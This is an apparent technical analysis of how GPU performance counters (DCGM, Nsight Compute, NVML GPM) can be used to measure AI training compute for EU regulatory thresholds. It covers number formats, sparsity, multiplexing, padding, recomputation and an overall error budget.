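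The ordinary average is correct when the weights are shares of active cycles. In this example, the tensor cores would spend 43% of their active cycles on FP8 and 57% on BF16, and weighting the two peaks by those shares again gives 1,413 trillion. So an engineer needs to know whether a reported mixture refers to operations or to cycles.

The formula does not solve the regulator's problem, because its weights depend on the developer's account of which formats the run used. Pedersen and colleagues use the effective peak to calculate MFU from the operations that the training software reports. An inspector who instead used it to turn OFU into a total would still be relying on information from the developer.

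This can use up the Commission's margin quickly. Suppose a provider converts all its tensor activity at the BF16 rate although some of the work ran in FP8. The true total exceeds the reported one by the share of active cycles spent on FP8. Once that share passes 30%, or about 46% of total operations, the report is outside the margin even if everything else is exact.

An honest developer might not know the exact mixture either. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel for each multiplication, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the kernel may not match the format the programmer requested. For example, cuBLAS may run TF32 work on kernels that rely heavily on the 16-bit pipeline. Nvidia's definition of tensor activity also includes integer matrix multiplication. Integer operations are not FLOP, but some developers use them to run trained models efficiently.

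### Structured sparsity

Ampere and later chips can skip some multiplications by zero. The developer sets two of every four neighbouring parameters in the model to zero, and the tensor cores then process only the other two. Nvidia calls this structured sparsity and advertises twice the normal peak rate for it.

The doubled figure includes multiplications that the hardware never performs, as a reply in the forum thread *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)* explains. Another reply cites academic measurements on an A100, where an ordinary 16 × 8 × 16 instruction took 24.4 cycles to return its result and a sparse 16 × 8 × 32 instruction took 24.3. The sparse instruction covers twice as much of the matrix in almost the same time because half the values are zero.

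Tensor activity should therefore be about the same for both instructions, and the conversion gives the number of operations actually performed if the engineer uses the ordinary peak. Using the sparse peak doubles the total. On an H100, the sparse BF16 peak would be about 1,978 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the ordinary FP8 peak, so an inspector who finds that number in a report should ask which peak it is.

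The same ambiguity may affect profiler percentages. The user who started the thread could not get an instruction-based utilization reading above 50% with ordinary multiplications on an RTX 3090, and asked whether the tool was comparing them with the sparse peak. Nobody in the thread answered. If the tool uses the sparse peak, multiplying its percentage by the ordinary peak would understate the work by half.

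### Counters for individual formats

Nsight Compute can remove most of the ambiguity. Its newer versions count tensor-core operations separately by input format and, for the 16-bit formats, by the format of the sums, so an engineer who uses these counts does not have to know how many operations each instruction performs. The thread *Tensor Core Flops* lists the counters for one Ampere chip. They cover BF16, FP16, TF32, 64-bit floating-point numbers and three sizes of integer, but not FP8, which Nvidia introduced later.

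Most of the entries also have separate versions for work with and without sparsity. The descriptions do not make clear whether the sparse version includes the skipped multiplications. An engineer could test this by running a sparse multiplication of known size and checking whether the count matches the full matrix or half of it.

Hardware counters add little overhead, but according to Nvidia's guide, the chip can collect only a limited number at once. To collect more, Nsight Compute runs each kernel several times and restores its memory between runs. By default, it also runs kernels one after another, even if they would normally overlap, and fixes the clock speed. The counters that Yang and colleagues used for the CUDA cores add even more overhead because the tool must insert code into the kernels.

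Yang and colleagues tried to limit the overhead by reading one counter per run of their program. But TensorFlow, their training software, tunes itself at the start and could choose different algorithms in each run, so they had to install an extra package to make its choices repeatable. Repeating a short test this way is reasonable, but developers would not accept it for a training run that lasts months on thousands of GPUs.

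DCGM may let an engineer calculate operations without asking the developer for the mixture of number formats. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for users of a research computing cluster, lists separate activity readings for 16-bit, 8-bit floating-point, 64-bit and integer work on the tensor cores. If these work as described, the engineer could multiply each reading by the peak rate for its format and add the results. But the institute marks them as "if available", and Nvidia's table of profiling metrics has only the combined tensor activity. An inspector would have to query the GPUs to find out whether they support the separate readings.

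Where DCGM's tensor activity readings do not separate number formats, a workable compromise would be to profile a few training steps with Nsight Compute, calculate each format's share, and apply those shares to the readings for the whole run. Training repeats nearly the same calculation many thousands of times, so a small sample should represent it well as long as the settings stay the same. The settings changed during the run on 6,144 GPUs, so an inspector would have needed a separate profile for the BF16 periods and a reliable record of when each one began and ended.

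## Collecting the counts: exact counting, sampling, multiplexing and replay

Nsight Compute can profile a few training steps and DCGM can monitor the rest of the run, but the two tools collect counts very differently. Nsight Compute repeats each kernel until it has read every requested counter, which gives complete counts but disrupts the program. DCGM does not disrupt the program, but on some chips it measures a given metric only part of the time. A newer interface, NVML GPM, avoids both problems on the H100 and later chips, though it does not provide everything a meter needs.

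### Why a GPU cannot count everything at once

An Nvidia GPU produces far more kinds of events than it can count at once. Nvidia's guide to Nsight Compute divides the counting hardware into "counter domains", which differ in how and where on the chip they collect counts. Each domain can collect only a few counters at a time, and the exact number depends on which counters the user selects.

Some older chips also had event counters on only some of their SMs. Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for an early version of CUPTI, gives the example of a device with eight SMs and counters on four. The software adds the four counts and doubles the sum. This works when a kernel fills the whole chip, but a kernel that ran on one SM would show either twice its true count or zero. The interface described in the manual does not support Turing or later chips.

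Many readings also need more than one counter. For tensor activity, the chip has to count both active tensor cycles and all cycles over the same period.

An engineer who wants more counters than the GPU can collect at once can repeat the work and read different counters each time (replay), or run it once and switch among the counters (multiplexing). A compute meter needs very few counters, so asking for fewer is often the best choice.

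### Replay in Nsight Compute

Nsight Compute inserts libraries into the program and intercepts each kernel launch. It sorts the requested counters into groups that it can collect together and runs the kernel once for each group. Each run is called a "pass". Before the first pass, it saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access. After that pass, it works out which part of the memory the kernel changed, restores that part and runs the kernel again with the next group of counters. Otherwise, a kernel that overwrites its input would work on different data in each pass.

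Nsight Compute runs kernels one at a time so that each event can be attributed to the kernel that caused it. It holds the clock at its base speed because the chip would otherwise tend to run faster in later passes, although overheating can still slow it. It also empties the caches between passes.

These measures affect a kernel's running time but not the amount of arithmetic it does. A matrix multiplication requires the same number of operations at any clock speed, as long as the program selects the same kernel. An engineer can therefore take the operation count from Nsight Compute and the running time from a normal run. Pedersen and colleagues did something similar when they tested OFU on 500 random matrix multiplications for each chip and number format. They ran each multiplication for five minutes under Nsight Systems, a lighter profiler, and then once in Nsight Compute to count the operations.

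There seem to be no published measurements of how much replay slows down AI training. Nvidia's guide lists what adds to the overhead, including the number of passes, the amount of memory to restore and a one-time setup for the first kernel, but gives no slowdown factor. Pedersen and colleagues say only that the overhead of such profilers is "non-trivial".

A rough calculation suggests that the overhead of replay could be very large. Suppose a training job occupies 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. At most 16 GB of the saved copy fits in the remaining space, so Nsight Compute has to send at least 48 GB to the host computer. The connection carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so the transfer takes at least 0.75 seconds. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in a 16-bit format at 70% of the chip's peak takes about 1.6 milliseconds. Saving the memory would therefore take more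 than 450 times as long as the multiplication, and Nsight Compute would have to save it again for the next kernel.

This overhead disappears if all the requested counters fit into a single pass, because Nsight Compute then doesn't need to save any memory. An engineer who only wants to know how many operations each kernel performs should therefore request only the operation counters. But even with a single pass, the tool runs kernels one at a time at a reduced clock speed. In a large training run, the GPUs wait for one another at every step, so profiling one would slow all the others. Replay also adds to the work the meter is supposed to measure, since the chip repeats the arithmetic in every pass. It therefore suits spot checks but not continuous metering.

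### Kernel, application and range replay

The procedure described above is kernel replay, which is the default. Kernels that wait for a response from the host hang when replayed, because the response arrives only during the first pass. Kernels that exchange gradients with other GPUs would probably hang too, because the other GPUs do not repeat their side of the exchange. This is not a serious problem for a compute meter, because such kernels do little or no matrix multiplication and the engineer can exclude them.

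In application replay, Nsight Compute runs the whole program once for each pass. It does not need to save or restore memory, and kernels that depend on the host run normally. But every run repeats the program's startup, including any slow data loading. The program also has to launch the same kernels in every run, because the tool combines the counts by matching kernels with the same name and number of thread blocks. If several kernels match, it pairs them in the order they ran.

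In range replay, the engineer marks the start and end of a range in the program, and Nsight Compute records and repeats everything the program sends to the GPU in between. Kernels within the range can overlap as they normally would. The tool reports one total for the range instead of a count for each kernel, but a compute meter needs only the total from a training step. The tool can't record every kind of instruction to the driver. For example, it does not support ranges that launch CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of kernels.

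A fourth mode, application range replay, avoids this restriction by rerunning the whole program for each pass and collecting only the totals for the marked range. This may be the best way to count the operations in a training step whose kernels have to overlap, if restarting the program several times is practical.

### DCGM's metric groups and multiplexing

DCGM reports a value once per second by default, and at most once every 100 milliseconds, but it may not have observed the counter for the whole interval.

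According to Nvidia's documentation, DCGM can collect SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity and 32-bit arithmetic activity together on a T4, a Turing-generation GPU. Activity readings for the 64-bit units and the ordinary 16-bit units each belong to a separate subgroup, and DCGM cannot collect either at the same time as tensor activity. It can collect memory activity, engine activity and data traffic readings alongside any of these. The groups differ between chips. On a V100, DCGM cannot collect tensor activity together with SM activity or occupancy. An older Nvidia reference attributes such conflicts to groups using the same hardware.

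If a user requests readings that conflict, DCGM multiplexes them automatically, much as CPU profilers do. It measures each group for part of the time and estimates the whole from that part. Nvidia says users may not notice this. A reported tensor activity of 40% looks the same whether DCGM measured the tensor cores for the whole second or only part of it.

A compute meter can avoid multiplexing by requesting only tensor activity from the profiling counters. It also needs the clock speed, but that is a separate device-status reading. Multiplexing becomes a risk when someone adds other readings, such as 64-bit activity on a T4. Nvidia's current documentation associates the groups with "older hardware" but does not identify the chips that no longer need them. An engineer can list the groups for a particular GPU with one command and should keep the output with the readings.

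Multiplexing can also produce false zeros. If DCGM has to report faster than it can rotate through the groups, it returns zero for readings it has not yet collected. If the true tensor activity were 40% and half the reported values were false zeros, the average would be 20% and the estimated FLOP would be half the true figure. The engineer can't just delete the zeros, because an idle GPU also produces them. DCGM returns blank values while paused, and these are easier to recognize.

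Nvidia does not say how short the interval must be before zeros appear. An engineer could find out by running a constant load with Nvidia's load generator and shortening the interval step by step. Any zero in the middle of the test would come from the collection method.

### When the load and the meter alternate together

Multiplexing works well when the observed seconds are typical of the rest, but it can fail completely when the load is periodic. Suppose DCGM switches between two groups every second, so it observes tensor activity only every other second. The training program also alternates between one second of matrix multiplication at 100% tensor activity and one second of communication at 0%, so the true average is 50%.

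| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Estimated tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tensor activity | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% (true average) |
| DCGM observes odd seconds | 100% | not observed | 100% | not observed | 100% |
| DCGM observes even seconds | not observed | 0% | not observed | 0% | 0% |

The estimate is either twice the true value or zero, and a longer run does not correct it. The one-second turns are an assumption, because Nvidia does not publish how long DCGM observes each group. But training does have this kind of rhythm, since every step repeats nearly the same sequence of computation and communication.

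The two periods are unlikely to stay exactly matched. If the training cycle took 2.1 seconds instead of 2, each observed second would start slightly earlier in the cycle than the last. The estimate would be too high for a while and then too low, and the errors would cancel about every 42 seconds. If DCGM chose at random which second of each pair to observe, an hour would give 1,800 independent observations, and their average would usually fall within about 2.3 percentage points of the true 50%.

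In a training run on many machines, the errors would probably partly cancel, because the monitoring software on each machine starts at a different moment. An engineer who suspects a problem can measure the same job while requesting only tensor activity. If the average changes noticeably, the multiplexed figure was wrong.

### NVML GPM

Since October 2022, NVML has included a set of functions called GPM that avoids multiplexing. The software takes one sample at the start of an interval and another at the end, and NVML calculates the readings from the two, according to Nvidia's *GPM Functions*. GPM works only on Hopper and later generations.

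Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a presentation from RWTH Aachen University, that the underlying counters run continuously, so short bursts of work between samples still count. In the alternating example, GPM would give 50% for any two-second interval, wherever it began. The samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, the same as DCGM's minimum interval. Wassermann and colleagues also saw no interference between GPM and DCGM or Nvidia's profilers, so an inspector might be able to leave GPM running while an engineer profiles the same chip.

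GPM has readings for any tensor activity and for integer, 64-bit and 16-bit tensor work. These help with the problem of number formats, especially by separating out integer operations. But Wassermann and colleagues' list has no entry for FP8, so GPM might not be enough to convert readings from a training run that mixes FP8 and BF16 into a measure of compute.

More importantly, GPM shows only percentages for the time between two samples, not the raw counts. An electricity meter, by contrast, shows a running total, so two readings a year apart are enough to calculate the year's consumption. A GPM collector can avoid gaps by using the closing sample of one interval as the opening sample of the next, but it still needs the clock speed to convert each percentage into FLOP. If Nvidia made the count of active tensor cycles available, an engineer could multiply it by the FLOP per cycle for the number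 format in use, without needing the clock speed.

Users can also get GPM readings through nvidia-smi, but Wassermann and colleagues found that they arrive one interval late. In their test, with a reading every 90 seconds, a data transfer that ended at 17:18:58 appeared in the GPM columns at 17:21:07 instead of 17:19:36. This delay does not change the total for a long run, but it could cause errors if an inspector used the readings to separate one job from another, or a BF16 period from an FP8 period.

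### Sampling the clock

DCGM's momentary clock readings add further error. Pedersen and colleagues sampled the clock 1,000 times a second during the sustained multiplication on an H100 that averaged 1,352 MHz. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a standard deviation of 32 MHz, so a single reading would typically be off by 2% or 3%, and occasionally by more than 10%.

They tested how much this matters by running 16-bit matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds and recording tensor activity and clock speed every second. They kept only every fifth, tenth, twentieth or thirtieth reading and compared the resulting OFU with the OFU from the full series. Three of the tests used matrices of a fixed size, and the fourth switched between the largest and smallest matrices every ten seconds. The table gives the 95% error in percentage points.

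| Interval between readings | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 × 8,192 | 16,384 × 16,384 | Alternating sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | ±0.01 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 | ±0.03 |
| 10 seconds | ±0.04 | ±0.13 | ±0.18 | ±0.06 |
| 20 seconds | ±0.07 | ±0.15 | ±0.06 | ±0.15 |
| 30 seconds | ±0.03 | ±0.18 | ±0.22 | ±0.17 |

The largest error, 0.22 points on an OFU of about 55%, would change the estimated FLOP by 0.4%, while the Commission allows a margin of 30%. The errors do not increase steadily with the interval, which suggests that some of the variation in the table is random.

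The experiment shows how little accuracy a collector loses by reading less often, but it does not show how accurate the one-second readings were. It also used fairly steady loads. In the alternating test, each cycle lasted 20 seconds, so a reading every 20 seconds would always have caught the same matrix size. The error stayed small, probably because both sizes kept the chip about equally busy. Alternating between computing and idling would have been a harder test.

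For example, suppose a GPU spends half of each interval at 100% tensor activity and 1,800 MHz, and the other half idle at 345 MHz. The clock runs faster in the busy half, so 84% of all cycles are active. Multiplying 84% by a clock reading of 1,800 MHz gives a FLOP estimate 68% too high, while a reading of 345 MHz gives one 68% too low. These errors cancel over many intervals if the clock readings fall in both halves equally often. If the collector always reads the clock in the busy half, every estimate is 68% too high.

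The interval also has an upper limit. Pedersen and colleagues report that DCGM averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, so they recommend reading it at least once every 30 seconds. If each value covers only the latest 30 seconds, a collector that reads once a minute would miss half the run.

### Random error, gaps and bias

Clock noise is a random error as long as the readings do not follow the rhythm of the load. If a single reading has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard error of

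σ / √n

so four times as many readings halve the error. The clock variation on the H100 was 2.4% of the mean, which at an OFU of 55% is about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 readings, the standard error would be 0.13 points and the 95% error about ±0.26. Pedersen and colleagues found almost the same, ±0.22 points, with about 100 readings on a GB200. For a training run that lasts weeks and uses thousands of GPUs, this error would be negligible.

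Bias does not shrink in this way, because it pushes every reading in the same direction. When Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the measured speed of matrix multiplications on a GB200, OFU was still about one percentage point too low after they corrected for tile padding. They sampled the counters 10,000 times a second for five minutes, or three million times per multiplication, and suspect that the sampling itself caused the error. More samples would not have removed it. If the same error occurred in a fleet with a true OFU of 20%, the total would be 5% too low, regardless of the number of GPUs.

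Bias can also come from misunderstanding what a reading measures. Nvidia's *GPM Enums* defines the tensor reading as a percentage of time, but Wassermann and colleagues found that it sometimes exceeded the percentage of time the GPU was active. They found the same contradiction for SM activity and traced it to changes in clock speed. That reading is a share of cycles, and a busy second at a high clock speed contains more cycles than an idle second at a low one.

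They then compared GPM with Nsight Compute on several scientific programs. The raw GPM values differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28 percentage points for SM activity and 9 for occupancy. After correction, the differences fell to 2.3 and 0.95 points. Part of the original difference was not an error, because GPM's average included time when no kernel was running. The correction removed that time and also adjusted for the clock. An inspector who compared the two tools without knowing this could easily conclude that one of them was broken.

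Gaps are a different problem because the missing work leaves no reading to average. If a collector fails for three days of a 60-day run, 5% of the run is missing, however precise the other readings are. The engineer can fill the gap with the average from the surrounding days, but this assumes that the GPUs worked at their usual rate during the gap. Job records or power measurements can support that assumption. Treating the gap as zero would understate the total by about 5% if training continued, and filling it would overstate the total by about 5% if training stopped.

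## Adding up the errors: what counters overcount and undercount in AI training

Even if a collector never misses a reading, its total will usually exceed the number of required operations, mostly because of padding and recomputation. The chip did execute this extra arithmetic, so counting it is an error only when a provider uses the total to estimate the compute that the EU's guidelines count. In tests on large matrix multiplications, the difference between the reading and what the chip executed is much smaller.

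### Tile padding

To multiply two matrices, a GPU divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a block of threads. If the tiles don't fit evenly, the software fills the last ones with zeros and the tensor cores process them in full. Suppose each tile covers T_M rows and T_N columns of the result, and the kernel works through the shared dimension K in steps of T_K. The number of rows then becomes

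M_eff = ⌈M / T_M⌉ × T_M

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. N and K grow in the same way, and the chip executes 2 × M_eff × N_eff × K_eff operations instead of 2MNK.

Multiplying two 4,100 × 4,100 matrices with tiles of 128 × 256 × 64 pads the three dimensions to 4,224, 4,352 and 4,160. The chip executes 1.53 × 10^11 FLOP, 11% more than the 1.38 × 10^11 given by 2MNK. With sides of 4,096, the tiles fit exactly and there is no overhead, so going from 4,096 to 4,100 adds 0.3% to the required work but 11% to the executed work.

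Many kernels on the H100 and later chips also group thread blocks into clusters, and the tiles have to fill whole clusters. If the kernel in this example paired its tiles along the rows, it would round 33 tiles up to 34, and the overhead would rise to 14%. The effect is stronger for small matrices. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives a case in which 0.39% more required work leads to 50% more arithmetic, because the chip processes six tiles instead of four.

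Pedersen and colleagues used Nsight Compute to measure the overhead for square matrices. When the sides were multiples of 128 and at least 4,096, the overhead averaged 2% to 3% and peaked at about 9%. For randomly chosen sides in the same range, it averaged about 5% and peaked at about 12%, so the 11% in the example is close to the worst case. For sides below 512, it could exceed 50%, but training a large model rarely uses matrices that small.

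An operator can sometimes calculate the padding without profiling. The names of kernels in Nvidia's nvJet family include the tile and cluster sizes, and predictions based on these names came within 1,000 FLOP of the measured count in every case that Pedersen and colleagues tested. For these kernels, a record of kernel names and matrix sizes would be enough. Kernel names in the other families that cuBLAS uses do not include all the sizes.

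Another kind of waste looks similar but does not affect the count. Nvidia describes a multiplication that fills an A100's 108 SMs with one tile each. A slightly wider matrix needs 117 tiles, so the chip processes 108 and then spends almost as long on the last nine. The running time roughly doubles, but executed work rises by only 8%. A count based on tensor activity should remain accurate, since tensor activity falls while most SMs are idle. An estimate based on GPU-hours and a fixed utilization would nearly double.

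Padding is worst when a GPU generates text for a few users at a time, as Siavashi and colleagues found on an H100. In *TokenJoule* (2026), Karfakis, Yao and colleagues found the same on an A100, which executed up to 64 times the useful matrix arithmetic when running an 8-billion-parameter model. If generating synthetic training data accounted for 5% of the required operations and the chip executed eight times the operations needed for that part, the total count would be 35% too high. Larger batches waste a smaller share of the arithmetic. With 64-row tiles, a batch of 32 would waste only half.

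### Recomputation

Recomputation can add more operations than padding does. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four, or by about 33%.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that trained an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counter-based OFU was 34%. The software's formula had left out the repeated forward pass. When the team included it, MFU rose to 33%, close to OFU, which indicates that the counter had measured the executed operations well.

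However, under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not count recomputation, so the original 26% is closer to the legal quantity. A provider that used 34% would report 31% more operations than required. The required total would be 24% below the reported one, which is still within the margin, but only six percentage points would remain for errors in the chip count, the hours and the peak rate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that MFU is less sensitive to recomputation than counter-based measures because it follows training progress instead of executed operations.

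Developers can reduce the extra work by recomputing only the results that take up a lot of memory and little arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the ratio of executed to required operations for this method as approximately

1 + s / 6h

where s is the number of tokens in a training sequence and h is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, utilization was 57.0% with recomputation and 56.3% without it, a difference of 1.2%. The difference grows with longer sequences. With 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, the formula gives about 8%.

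An operator can't use tensor activity to distinguish repeated work from the original forward pass, because both run the same matrix multiplications. To subtract the repeated work, the operator has to know the software's settings.

### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

OFU leaves out everything the CUDA cores do. Pedersen and colleagues justify this with a finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the FLOP in a transformer encoder layer, a standard building block of language models. If the aim is to count all floating-point operations, the omission is a meter error, but only of 0.2%. The usual formulas for required operations leave out the same work.

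The 99.8% figure may not apply to other architectures. The study also covers hybrid models that combine attention with Mamba layers, a different way of processing long sequences, but it gives no such figure for them. An H100's CUDA cores can do a sixteenth as many FLOP per cycle as its tensor cores, so in a fleet with an OFU of 20%, fully busy CUDA cores could add almost a third to the counted work. Ordinary training should stay far below that because the CUDA cores spend much of their time waiting for data, but a developer could deliberately move work to them.

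These units also have no single correct count. *Counting Without Running* (2025) points out that one division in a program, or a function such as an exponential, can become several operations on the hardware. An auditor who wanted to include this work would have to say whether to count operations in the program or on the hardware.

Text generation can cause a larger undercount, because some software multiplies matrices on the CUDA cores when there are few requests. *Tilus* (2025) profiled kernels from Ladder, a system for running models stored in low-precision numbers, and found that they did not use the tensor cores at all in one such case. For batches of 16 or more, Ladder switched to the tensor cores but padded the batch so much that it issued up to eight times as many tensor instructions as necessary. A tensor-core counter can therefore miss the same software's matrix multiplication entirely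 or heavily overcount it, depending on the number of requests.

### Work that may not belong in the total

People can agree on what a chip executed and still disagree about how much compute a model required. *Innata-0* (2026) reports two MFU figures for the same training run of a video model, 25.28% and 31.04%. The higher figure includes the forward pass of a frozen encoder, a separate network that prepares the video data and is not itself trained during the run. Both figures exclude padding and recomputation. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests including the encoder, but the guidelines do not mention this case. Including the encoder raises the total by 23%, a larger change than tile padding usually causes.

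The Commission's approximation of 6 × P × D also leaves out part of attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar formula and estimates the omission at about 2% of the model's operations. The omission grows with the length of the text relative to the model's width, but the annex to the guidelines instead tests whether the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Almost any language model passes that test, even with a context so long that attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. A counter would include this work, so a reading higher than the formula's estimate may mean that the formula is too simple.

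Interruptions also lower average utilization. The Beam model trained at 21% MFU in steady state but averaged 18% over all executed steps, because the system took time to speed up after each restart. A provider that applied the 21% figure to the whole run would overstate its compute by 17%. A counter that ran continuously would include the slow periods.

However, a counter would also include training steps lost in a crash. If developers resume from a saved copy of the model, the chips repeat every step taken since that copy was saved, and the counter includes both attempts. The guidelines exclude failed experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, but they don't address steps lost in a crash.

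### Tests on 3,500 matrix multiplications

Nvidia tested 500 random matrix multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the speed each multiplication achieved. They then corrected OFU for padding by multiplying it by 2MNK and dividing by the number of operations Nsight Compute counted.

| Chip and format | Mean error before correction (points) | Within 2 points before correction | Mean error after correction (points) | Within 2 points after correction |
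|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 64% | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 44% | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 73% | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 86% | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 65% | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 96% | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 87% | 1.15 | 95% |

After the correction, the mean error on the H100 was less than 0.1 percentage points for 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so padding explained almost all of the difference. The study's stated accuracy of 2 percentage points or better after correction is slightly too generous, because 5% of the NVFP4 multiplications had larger errors.

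On the GB200, the correction halved the mean error for TF32 but barely changed it for the other three formats, with a slight increase for FP8. Padding had raised OFU, while the unexplained error of about one point had lowered it. Because these errors partly cancel, a raw GB200 reading can look accurate even though it contains both.

The correction requires a separate profiling pass, which a fleet monitor does not perform, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to what DCGM would report day to day. But even these come from single multiplications that ran for five minutes, without recomputation, communication or restarts.

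### Comparison with 608 training jobs

The same study compared OFU with the MFU that training software reported for 608 H100 jobs, which ran over two weeks in 2025 and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean the two figures rose and fell in perfect proportion. It reached 0.78 only after Pedersen and colleagues dropped 82 jobs whose software used faulty formulas.

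Over all 608 jobs, OFU and MFU differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the mean MFU of 25.1%. A difference that large would fit within the Commission's margin but leave little room for other errors. Mean OFU was 25.0%, almost the same as mean MFU, so differences in individual jobs cancelled across the fleet, partly by luck. The faulty formulas had raised MFU above OFU in the jobs they affected, so OFU must have been higher than MFU on average in the others, as padding and recomputation would suggest.

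The 6.2 points include more than the counter's error, because MFU is also an estimate and does not include the same work. But the study's conclusion that large disagreements "consistently traced back" to mistakes in the formulas is too strong. Of the jobs that remained after excluding the 82 faulty ones, 16.7% (about 88) still differed by more than 10 points, and the study does not explain them. At a true utilization of 25%, a reading of 35% would be just inside the Commission's margin, while a reading of 15% would be far outside it.

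Agreement was much better for large jobs, which matter most for the EU threshold. In the groups that used 768 or more GPUs, the mean difference ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points, or 2% to 12% of each group's MFU. These groups contain 158 jobs, but some seem to be repeats of the same workload, such as the nine largest, which had nearly identical MFU. Among 48 jobs on 16 GPUs, the mean difference was 12.2 points, about half their MFU. The difference varied little between those jobs, which suggests a common cause that the study did not identify.

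A later test followed the training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that switched between number formats. The correlation between OFU and MFU was 0.718 for individual readings and 0.977 for the averages of the 174 jobs that made up the run. The two agreed to within one percentage point on average, but the relative error is unknown because the study does not give the run's MFU.

### Two faulty formulas

The job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54.27% was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. The model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The training software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, so its total was about three times the correct one. After the correction, MFU was 18.45%, while the counters had measured 25.58%.

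The counters had revealed the mistake, but their reading was not the required total either. It was 39% above the corrected figure, so a report based on it would have been barely within the margin. Pedersen and colleagues do not explain the remaining gap. It could come from recomputation, or from padding, because a mixture-of-experts model divides its work into smaller matrices.

The other fault affected hybrid models with 8 billion parameters. The software treated every layer as attention plus a dense network, although some layers were other types that need less arithmetic. It reported an MFU of 24.51%, compared with an OFU of 15.56%. After the developers corrected the formula, the software reported an MFU of about 18% for later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs, and OFU was less than one percentage point higher.

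In both cases, the uncorrected MFU was well above OFU. A chip can't do the required work with far fewer operations than the work requires, so the formula must be wrong when this happens, unless a lot of arithmetic ran outside the tensor cores or the operator used the wrong peak rate. An OFU above MFU is harder to interpret, since recomputation and padding also produce it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research service published, also notes that complex architectures make compute difficult to estimate and calls for standard methods.

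### Independent evidence

The OFU study was written entirely by Nvidia employees, and an internal research group ran the 608 jobs. The company has an interest in showing that its chips' counters are useful. That doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't check the job data, and no one seems to have published an independent replication.

The closest check comes from Karfakis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the research institute imec. They built a model that predicts hardware activity from tile sizes and compared its predictions with Nsight Compute measurements in 151 runs, including training and text generation. The average error was 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. These averages cover memory traffic as well as matrix operations, so they do not give the error for FLOP alone. The results support the padding explanation, but the team did not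 test OFU or DCGM's tensor activity.

*Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training on supercomputers, checked the standard formula for counting a transformer's operations against Nsight Compute. The paper reports that the two matched in a small experiment but gives no error figure.

Other researchers could easily repeat most of Nvidia's matrix tests, because six of the seven combinations used publicly available software. The seventh, the NVFP4 test, relied on an internal program. Repeating the comparison with training jobs would be harder, because an operator would have to share both its counter readings and the details of its models.

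### An error budget for a cooperative operator

The table combines these results for an operator who wants to estimate required operations and has configured the tools correctly. Percentages show the effect on the total unless stated otherwise.

| Source | Type | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sampling | Meter error | Up to about 0.4% either way in steady tests |
| Unexplained GB200 error | Meter error | 5% too low if OFU is 20% and the one-point error persists |
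| Arithmetic outside the tensor cores | Meter error | 0.2% too low for a standard transformer; unknown for some other models |
| Number format | Conversion error | Small if the operator knows the mixture; up to a factor of two between BF16 and FP8 |
| Tile padding | Executed but not required | 2% to 5% too high for large matrices, and up to 12% |
| Recomputation | Executed, but the guidelines do not require it | 1% to 8% too high if selective; 33% if full |
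| Text generation in small batches | Executed but not required | Up to 64 times too high for that part of the work |
| Steps repeated after a failure | Executed; legal status unclear | Depends on the run |

Effects that always push in the same direction multiply. On H100s, 5% padding and full recomputation would make the reading about 1.05 × 1.33, or 1.4 times the required total. The required total would then be 28% below the reading, just inside the Commission's 30% margin if everything else were exact. With 11% padding and full recomputation, it would be 32% below, outside the margin. With the usual 5% padding and selective recomputation, which adds 1.2%, it would be only 6% below.

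A cooperative operator can get a much more accurate figure by correcting the reading. The same short Nsight Compute profile that shows the mixture of number formats also gives the ratio of executed to required operations. Dividing the counter total by this ratio removes the overcount from both padding and recomputation, as long as the formula is correct and the settings don't change.

Suppose the remaining uncertainty is 3% for this ratio, 5% for the number formats and 2% for the chip count and hours. If these errors are independent, they combine to

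√(3² + 5² + 2²) ≈ 6%

If all three errors have the same sign, they add up to about 10%. Either result leaves most of the margin unused. The three error sizes are assumptions, but the 2% to 12% differences in Nvidia's large jobs suggest they are reasonable for a familiar model on a large cluster.

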